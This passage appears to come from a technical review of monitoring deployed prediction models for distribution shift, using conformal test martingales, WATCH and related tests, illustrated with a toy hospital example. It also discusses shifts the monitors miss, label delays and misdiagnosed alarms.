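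These results make CALD look more dependable than it would be in use, because nobody can know beforehand which of two models will do better on a given shift. Nguyen and colleagues also used data from the known shifts to choose the learning rate separately for each data set and model, and they point out that their false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover this tuning. With a fixed learning rate and TabPFN alone, CALD raised no alarm on 50% of benign batches on average and detected 80% of harmful ones.

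Requiring that the model's average confidence also drop before an alarm is raised increased correct silence from 50% to 83% and lowered detection only from 80% to 77%. This second condition relies on the model becoming less confident when it becomes less accurate. On the bank data, the model lost confidence under a harmless shift, so the false alarms remained. With an overconfident model, the condition would suppress correct alarms. The model's confidence is the same in worlds A and B because a change in young patients' outcomes does not affect it.

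The size of a shift also affects whether CALD flags it. In a simulation with matched harmful and harmless shifts, CALD detected harmful shifts more often as the loss of accuracy grew. It stayed near chance on a small harmless shift, but larger harmless shifts triggered it. The theory behind the method covers only extreme shifts, and its formal condition failed on all ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. They did find the mechanism the theory predicts, a conflict between the two goals, on nine of the ten.

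### Models that adapt as they go

*Test-time adaptation* updates a deployed model using the unlabelled data it receives, to try to keep up with a shift. The updates can fail or make predictions worse, so the model needs its own monitor. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends sequential methods for tracking risk to models that change during deployment and have no test labels. The extended methods raise an alert when performance violates a criterion set in advance. The paper demonstrates them on a range of adaptation methods, data sets and types of shift.

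The two-worlds proof still holds when the model adapts without labels. The model receives the same inputs in worlds A and B, so it makes the same updates, and a monitor without labels computes the same values. Its estimate of the adapted model's risk can be correct in both worlds only if that risk is the same in both.

A monitor can also use the adapting model's own scores. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 method by Bar and colleagues in which a betting martingale on such scores drives the adaptation. This puts the guarantee at risk, because a conformal test martingale needs exchangeable scores, which a model that is still learning may not produce.

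Han and colleagues tested this on time series forecasts, following up on experiments by Han and Qu. A program corrects a frozen model's forecasts as the true values come in, and a martingale monitors the same errors that guide the corrections. The monitor therefore uses labels, but it has two problems that labels don't solve.

The scores change while the program learns, which can raise alarms even when the data do not drift. In a simulation without drift, the program had to estimate the noise level in the data. As the estimate settled, the average score rose from 90 to 96, so each new score looked unusually large compared with the earlier ones. With a normal warm-up period, every variant that learned the noise level raised an alarm in all 60 runs. Variants that kept the noise level fixed raised alarms in 1 to 3 of 60 runs, in line with the permitted 5%. Longer warm-up periods also removed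 the alarms.

Overlapping labels cause the other problem. Each forecast covers the next 96 time steps, so the labels of consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values, and one unusual value affects 96 scores in a row. To isolate this effect, Han and colleagues simulated scores from a correct model in unchanging conditions. With fresh noise for every forecast, the martingale crossed its threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs. With overlapping labels, it crossed in 58 or 59. Using only every 96th forecast restores the guarantee in this simulation but discards more than 98% of the scores. A hospital that forecasts every morning how many readmissions it will have over the next 90 days would face the same choice.

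The martingale also raised alarms on the errors of the frozen models, which learn nothing during deployment, so learning isn't the only source of false alarms on real data. On saved scores from the real streams, taking only every 96th score reduced the share of threshold crossings from about 65% to about 4%. This suggests that overlap was a large part of the problem, although using fewer scores also leaves less data for detecting anything.

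Adaptation can also hide a real change. When a change persisted, the program adapted to it within 96 steps, and its errors returned to normal. The frozen model's errors remained high and could still trigger an alarm later. Monitoring a frozen copy alongside the adapting model would therefore preserve evidence that adaptation removes. Another reason to keep the frozen copy is that, in Han and colleagues' tests with realistic feedback delays, it forecast better than the adapting version in 29 of 30 comparisons.

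### What a few labels buy

Telling worlds A and B apart takes few labels, about 57 with the linear bet and about 21 with the best possible bet. If the hospital can review only one patient in ten, it reaches 57 reviews after about 570 patients. At twenty patients a day, that takes about four weeks, compared with about three days if it reviewed every patient.

A hospital needn't spread its reviews evenly. If it reviewed only young patients, it would need about 49 reviews to detect the change in world B, but if it reviewed only old patients, it would never detect it. Selecting patients at random means the hospital doesn't have to guess which group will change.

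How the hospital selects patients for review matters more than how many it reviews. Suppose nothing has changed, but doctors are three times as likely to request a review when the prediction turned out wrong and the score is therefore high. High scores make up 30% of all patients but 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7) = 56% of reviewed ones. A martingale that compares the reviewed patients with the calibration set would soon raise a false alarm. Selection by age is less of a problem because it causes a covariate shift among the reviewed patients, which weights can correct.

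Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, propose a sequential test that uses many unlabelled cases to get more out of a few labels. It is meant for settings such as the evaluation of language models, where human judgments are expensive and automatic ones are cheap.

At each step, the tester receives a small batch of labelled cases and a batch of unlabelled ones, trains a model on the first and uses it to predict the labels of the second. A function K, which is always positive, turns these predictions into a single number K₀. The tester repeats the procedure on M simulated data sets drawn from the null hypothesis, which gives K₁ to K_M, and multiplies the wealth by

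(M + 1) · K₀ / (K₀ + K₁ + … + K_M)

If the null hypothesis is true, the real data set is exchangeable with the simulated ones. Each of the M + 1 numbers then has the same expected share of the total, 1/(M + 1), so the expected factor is 1. As with conformal bets, the bound on false alarms holds no matter how bad the predictions are. Tenzer and colleagues report that the method has more statistical power than other approaches even when the predictions are inaccurate and there are few unlabelled cases.

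The test detects any departure from the null distribution of inputs and labels together. To interpret a rejection, the user needs a further assumption. If the distribution of inputs given the label is fixed, a rejection means that the label frequencies have changed. If the distribution of inputs is fixed, it means a concept shift. The influx of young patients breaks the second assumption in both world A and world B, so a rejection in world A could be mistaken for a concept shift.

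Whether unlabelled cases contain any evidence also depends on the assumption. In the flu example, a label shift raises the share of coughing patients from 26% to 38%, which a thousand unlabelled records would show clearly. But if the distribution of inputs is fixed and known, the unlabelled cases look the same with and without a concept shift. All the evidence then comes from the labelled cases. A bettor who knew the right alternative could do just as well without the unlabelled ones, so any gain has to come from a better bet.

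The method also requires more knowledge than WATCH, because the tester has to simulate complete data sets under the null hypothesis, while WATCH needs only calibration records and a density ratio. If the simulated distribution is slightly wrong, the bound on false alarms up to step t increases by the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions of the data up to that step. That distance never shrinks as data arrive, so an approximation that is good enough for a short trial may not be for permanent monitoring.

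### What delay costs

Solozobov gives typical waits for labels of 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit.

With twenty patients a day and a 90-day wait for each label, the weighted martingale raises an alarm in world B roughly 93 days after the change. By then, the hospital has admitted about 1,860 patients. The prediction set misses the label for 41% of them, compared with 14% if only the ages had changed, a difference of about 500 misses. With immediate labels, the difference would have been about 15 misses.

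The input-only martingale can shorten the wait in world B. It typically raises its alarm on the second day, and the hospital could then have specialists review a random sample of the new patients instead of waiting for outcomes. If the specialists can judge the labels reliably, a few dozen reviews could show within a week or two whether the hospital is in world B. This doesn't work for a concept shift with unchanged inputs, because no alarm prompts the review. The hospital would catch that shift early only if it reviewed random samples routinely.

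Labels that arrive at different speeds create a further problem. If the label is readmission within 90 days, the hospital learns of a readmission on the day it happens but must wait 90 days to be sure that a patient was not readmitted. Suppose the model predicts no readmission for nearly everyone, so that readmitted patients get high scores. For the first 90 days of deployment, every label that arrives produces a high score. About 16 in a row are enough to take the linear bet past 100, even if the readmission rate has not changed.

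The hospital can prevent this false alarm by waiting until each patient's 90 days are over before using the label, and processing patients in order of admission. But it then can't use early readmissions as soon as they happen.

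## What stays hidden or ambiguous even with labels

When every label has arrived, the hospital can run WATCH's main martingale on all its patients. Some changes still leave that martingale flat, and some alarms have more than one possible cause.

### Shifts that leave the p-values uniform

A conformal test martingale uses only the p-values, and these depend on the data only through the scores. If the scores follow the same distribution after a change, new scores rank among old ones as they did before. The p-values stay independent and uniform, so no bet on them can be expected to gain. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) calls such a change cryptic. A change is cryptic only relative to a particular score, because another score may expose it.

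The paper's example has one input and one label with a joint normal distribution. The score is the true probability density of the label given the input before the change, so low scores mark unusual cases. This score is ideal for making prediction sets small, and Hallberg Szabadváry chose it to show that the problem doesn't come from a poor model.

Let μ_X and μ_Y be the means, σ_X and σ_Y the standard deviations, and ρ the correlation. The mean label for an input x is then

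μ_Y + β(x − μ_X), where β = ρ · σ_Y/σ_X

Labels scatter around this line with variance (1 − ρ²)σ_Y² whatever the input is, so the score depends only on a label's distance from the line. Now let the mean input rise by a and the mean label by b, with everything else as before. Measured from the old line, the new labels scatter just as widely, but their average distance above it is

b − βa

The scores keep their distribution exactly when b = βa, so any shift of the means along this line is cryptic, however large.

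Hallberg Szabadváry simulated 10,000 cases with both means at 0, both standard deviations at 1 and a correlation of 0.5, followed by 10,000 cases with different means. When the means moved to (20, 10), the old and new cases did not overlap. But β is 0.5 here, so the move followed the line, the p-values stayed uniform, and the Simple Jumper's wealth declined as it would have without a shift. A move to (2, 2), an eighth as far but off the line, raised the wealth above 10²⁵⁵.

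The first move is a pure covariate shift, though it can look like a concept shift because the typical label jumps from 0 to 10. The mean label for an input x is 0.5x before and after the move, with the same scatter, so the labels are larger only because the inputs are. The concept shift is in the second move, which raises the mean label for a given x from 0.5x to 0.5x + 1. Hallberg Szabadváry notes that predictions remain valid after the cryptic shift and that the prediction intervals stay as narrow as before. Judged by coverage, the martingale correctly stayed low after the first move and grew after the second.

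That result depends on a score that is correct for inputs around 20, where the original data contain no cases. A real model would have to extrapolate there. A random forest trained on the first 10,000 cases, for example, would predict a label of roughly 2 instead of 10, and its errors would set off the alarm.

Concept shifts can also be cryptic. The score in this example ignores whether a label lies above or below the line. Suppose a hospital's forecasts of length of stay were too long as often as they were too short, and then every stay begins to exceed its forecast, by the same distances as before. The hospital runs out of beds, but the p-values stay uniform and the prediction intervals keep their coverage.

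Hallberg Szabadváry left open which scores allow cryptic shifts. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) states that, for independent data, a shift is invisible to every martingale built on a score if and only if the score's distribution stays the same. The paper proves that equal distributions give uniform p-values and states the converse without proof. By this criterion, any score that gives the same value to different kinds of case has cryptic shifts. Nearly every score used in practice does this.

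Hallberg Szabadváry suggests that perfectly cryptic shifts may be rare with flexible models such as neural networks, although an adversary who knew the score and the original distribution might be able to design one. Small shifts that aren't perfectly cryptic can also go undetected for a long time. If the share of high scores in the toy hospital rises from 30% to 31%, even the best possible bet needs about 19,000 patients to reach 100, which takes more than two and a half years at twenty patients a day.

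### Concept shifts that cancel out

In the toy hospital, two equal and opposite changes are enough to produce a cryptic concept shift. Suppose a new virus makes outcomes harder to predict for the young, while a new treatment makes them easier to predict for the old. The chance of a high score rises from 0.1 to 0.3 for the young and falls from 0.5 to 0.3 for the old.

| | Coverage before | Coverage after |
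|---|---|---|
| Young patients | 90% | 70% |
| Old patients | 50% | 70% |
| All patients | 70% | 70% |

The overall share of high scores is still 30%, so the p-values stay uniform. The mix of ages hasn't changed, so the input-only martingale stays low and the correct weights are all equal. A monitor that tracks the loss has nothing to detect either, because the overall miss rate is still 30%.

Prinster and colleagues would count this shift as benign because they define harm by overall coverage. But prediction sets for the young now miss the true label three times as often as before.

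The hospital's records contain ample evidence of the change. The best possible bet on age and score together would reach 100 after about 39 patients. The evidence disappears when the hospital reduces each patient to a score and pools the two groups.

The hospital recovers the evidence if it ranks patients only within their own age group. If it again splits its wealth between one martingale per group and uses the linear bet on small p-values in both, it needs about 112 young patients, or 224 patients in all, for its wealth to reach 100.

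It could instead use a single stake for both groups, betting on small p-values for young patients and large ones for old patients. That detects this shift after only about 86 patients. But if young patients get worse and old patients stay the same, the losing bets on the old cancel nearly all the gains, and detection takes more than 4,000 patients. Separate stakes are slower to detect the first shift, but they protect against this long delay in the second.

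More groups would expose more of these cancellations, but detection slows down. Suppose the hospital splits its wealth equally among several groups of equal size, and the chance of a high score rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in just one of them:

| Number of groups | Patients needed from the affected group | Patients in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 97 |
| 2 | 112 | 224 |
| 10 | 146 | 1,460 |
| 100 | 195 | 19,500 |

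Splitting the wealth a hundred ways only doubles the number of affected patients the monitor needs. Most of the delay is because only one patient in a hundred belongs to the affected group. The table also assumes that every group has a large calibration set, which is harder to achieve with more groups.

A different score could avoid the split, but it would miss other shifts. Suppose the hospital gives a high score to young patients with large errors and to old patients with small ones. The shift that cancelled out before then raises the share of high scores from 30% to 50%, and the linear bet detects it after about 87 patients. But if large errors become 20 percentage points more common in both groups, the share of high scores stays at 30%, and the monitor misses a fall in coverage from 70% to 50%. The original score would have detected that fall, also after about 87 patients.

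The hospital could therefore run several scores side by side. In the Gaussian example, Hallberg Szabadváry suggests the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the centre of the data, accounting for correlations. This distance responds to the move to (20, 10), as does a weighted average of it and the original score, but that average may still miss other shifts.

When each score has its own martingale, the p-values can depend on one another because they come from the same patients. A Bonferroni correction is still valid. With ten martingales, each needs a threshold of 1,000 to keep the total chance of a false alarm at or below 1%. Hallberg Szabadváry notes that the stricter thresholds make subtle changes harder to detect. A test of all the p-values together could be more powerful, but it is harder to build because their joint distribution depends on how the scores are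 related, even though each p-value is uniform on its own.

### One alarm, two explanations

A weighted martingale can also grow because its density ratio is wrong. In the earlier case where the influx of young patients ended but the hospital kept its weights, 30% of new scores were high instead of the expected 14%. The same 30% would appear if 90% of patients were still young but a young patient's chance of a high score had risen from 0.1 to about 0.28.

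The p-values have the same distribution in both cases, so the wealth can't be used to tell them apart, even though the first case requires new weights and the second a new model. The toy hospital can tell which case it is in by counting how many patients are young. A real hospital with dozens of measurements per patient would have to estimate a density ratio over all of them, and it can't check that ratio with a simple count.

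One alternative is to test for a concept shift without committing to a ratio. If there has been no concept shift, the period a patient comes from gives no further information about the label once the patient's input is known. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no useful test of it exists without further assumptions when the inputs are continuous. If a test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm for every continuous distribution without a concept shift, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given concept shift. This holds for any sample size, even when the data are known to lie within fixed bounds.

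An artificial example shows why. Suppose the input is body temperature, recorded to many decimal places, and the tenth decimal is even for every patient before the change and odd for every patient afterwards. High scores have always been more common when that digit is odd. The relationship between the exact temperature and the label never changes, so there is no concept shift. But to anyone who doesn't check the tenth decimal, scores seem to have become worse at every temperature.

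A tester who suspected a code in that digit could check for it, but infinitely many other codes could be hidden in the decimals. Because no two patients share exactly the same temperature, no finite sample can rule them all out. A test that keeps its false-alarm limit for every such code therefore can't gain evidence from an ordinary concept shift.

The theorem doesn't apply if the input takes only a few values. With two age groups, for example, the hospital can test each group separately and combine the results, as the martingales for separate groups do.

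Shah and Peters also note that conditional independence is testable when one of the conditional distributions is known. For monitoring, it would be enough to know the probability that a patient with a given input arrived after the change, which determines the density ratio up to a constant. WATCH can have a testable null hypothesis because it includes a specific ratio, so an alarm may mean only that the ratio is wrong.

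Shah and Peters propose replacing this requirement with two regressions. In a monitoring problem, one would predict the label and the other the period, both from the input, and the test would check whether their errors are correlated. Moderately accurate regressions are enough, because the false-alarm rate depends on the product of their mean squared errors, which has to shrink faster than 1/n for n cases. But the test averages over all patients, so in the toy hospital's scores it would miss the shift that cancels out, a rise of 0.2 among the young and a fall of 0.2 among the old.

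### What a badly estimated ratio does to a test

Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, measured how often a wrong ratio passes for a concept shift. Their test compares one batch of old labelled cases with one batch of new ones:

1. It uses part of both batches to estimate the density ratio of the inputs, which supplies the weights, and the ratio of the old to the new probability of a label given its input, which serves as the score.
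2. It gives each remaining new case its own set of old cases, so that the results are independent.
3. It computes a weighted rank between 0 and 1 for each new case, in the same way as a weighted p-value.
4. It rejects the hypothesis of no concept shift if the average rank is too far below 0.5.

Hu and Lei chose this score because a concept shift may leave the average rank unchanged under common scores, such as the size of the prediction error. In the toy hospital, their score would reveal the shift that cancels out, since the average rank falls to 0.38 with the exact ratios and many old cases. But the hospital needs labelled patients from after the change to learn such a score.

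A badly estimated score only makes the test weaker. A badly estimated density ratio makes it reject when there has been no concept shift. In one of their simulations, four of the five inputs shifted and the labels depended on the inputs exactly as before, so every rejection was a false alarm. With 50 old cases for each new one and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the test rejected this often in 1,000 runs:

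| New cases | True ratio | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.9% | 5.4% | 7.7% | 21.5% |
| 500 | 5.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% | 41.7% |
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 69.0% |
| 5,000 | 5.6% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 100% |

Logistic regression had an advantage because its formula matched the simulated shift. The random forest did worse with more data even though its estimates improved. Between the first row and the last, the average error in its weights fell by about a quarter, but the number of ranked cases rose from 38 to 588, which made the test about four times as sensitive to the remaining error. Hu and Lei prove that the false-alarm rate approaches its nominal level if the ratio's error shrinks faster than 1/√K, where K is the number of ranked cases.

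*Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (2024) extends an earlier test by using p-values computed by comparing each case mainly with others that have similar inputs. Its theory is also approximate and applies to large samples.

Similarly, the weights in WATCH can become more accurate as data arrive, but the test also becomes more sensitive to their remaining errors, and the stream has no fixed end. Prinster and colleagues leave the effect of approximate weights to future work.

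On real data, nobody knows the true ratio, and two reasonable estimates can lead to opposite conclusions. Hu and Lei took the wing-noise measurements that Tibshirani and colleagues used, split them by wind speed, removed wind speed from the inputs and swapped a few cases between the two groups. When they estimated the ratio with logistic regression, the median p-value over 1,000 random splits was at most 0.003, which is strong evidence of a concept shift, but with a neural network it was between 0.29 and 0.50, which is no evidence of one.

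Hu and Lei trust the neural network more because its error rate in identifying which group a held-out case came from was 8% to 17%, compared with 20% to 74% for logistic regression. A hospital can make the same comparison without labels. It can also use unlabelled patients to estimate the ratio and save the labelled patients for the test, as Hu and Lei suggest. If two good classifiers lead to different test results, the alarm is weak evidence of a concept shift.

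### Inputs outside the old range

For some inputs, the data can't show whether a concept shift has occurred. Suppose the hospital starts admitting children, whom it has never treated before. If 60% of them have high scores, a new disease may be responsible, or children may always have been this hard to predict. The old data include no children, so they fit both explanations equally well.

Hu and Lei exclude this case by assuming that every kind of input that occurs in one period can also occur in the other. WATCH's null hypothesis specifies the density ratio only for inputs that were possible before the change, so it does not determine how common children should be.

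The weighted p-value also can't show whether predictions for children are accurate if the calibration set contains no children and the estimated ratio reflects that. A new child then carries practically all the weight, so the p-value equals the random number θ and stays uniform even if every prediction for children is wrong. WATCH's penalty for uninformative prediction sets changes θ to zero, which makes the p-value zero. With the linear bet on small p-values, twelve children in a row raise the wealth above 100, even if every prediction for them is excellent.

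Neither result depends on the children's scores. The alarm does show that the hospital's calibration data can't support predictions for these patients. The hospital has to look at their outcomes to find out how well the model works for them.

The same would happen with the cryptic Gaussian shift. Inputs around 20 lie far beyond nearly everything in a calibration set centred on 0. With an accurate density ratio, each new case would outweigh the whole calibration set, and the penalty would soon trigger an alarm. A standard martingale would stay low on the same stream, which is the better result here only because the score happens to be correct in a region without data.

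### When the diagnosis rule blames the wrong shift

WATCH classifies an alarm from the main martingale as a severe covariate shift if the input-only martingale has also fired, and as a concept shift if it hasn't. This classification can be wrong when both kinds of shift happen together, as in world B, where 90% of the toy hospital's patients are young and high scores among the young have risen from 0.1 to 0.4. The input-only martingale typically fires after about 28 patients and the main one after about 57, so WATCH attributes the alarm to a covariate shift too severe to adapt to.

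That diagnosis is wrong, because the change in ages alone would have raised coverage. This misdiagnosis is an inference from the rule, not a reported result, because Prinster and colleagues tested mild covariate shift, extreme covariate shift and concept shift only one at a time.

The mistake could lead the hospital to choose the wrong fix. After a covariate shift, old records of young patients are still accurate, so it makes sense to keep them and add new ones. Here, combining 500 old records with a 10% rate of high scores and 500 new ones with a 40% rate would give a rate of 25%, which is wrong for both periods.

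Checking the weights can catch this. In a shift too severe to adapt to, individual new cases carry a large share of the total weight. In this example, a young patient carries only about 0.2%, and the 1,000 calibration patients are still worth about 610 unweighted ones. The calibration set is large enough to handle the new mix of ages, so the cause must be a concept shift or a wrong ratio. Comparing young patients before and after the change would reveal the concept shift.

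A similar mistake can happen long after a harmless covariate shift. Suppose WATCH adapts to an influx of young patients in spring, and a new strain arrives in autumn. The input-only martingale has already crossed its threshold by then. If the rule counts that crossing, it will label the autumn alarm and every later one as a covariate shift. The hospital can avoid this by restarting the input-only martingale after each adaptation and comparing new inputs with recent ones.

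The rule can also misclassify a change in the inputs as a concept shift. For instance, the distance to the nearest training example can't be used to detect a change in the toy hospital's ages. When 87.5% of patients are old, WATCH therefore never starts to adapt, and the main martingale typically raises an alarm after about 163 patients. The rule would report a concept shift, and the hospital might discard records that are still accurate for both age groups.
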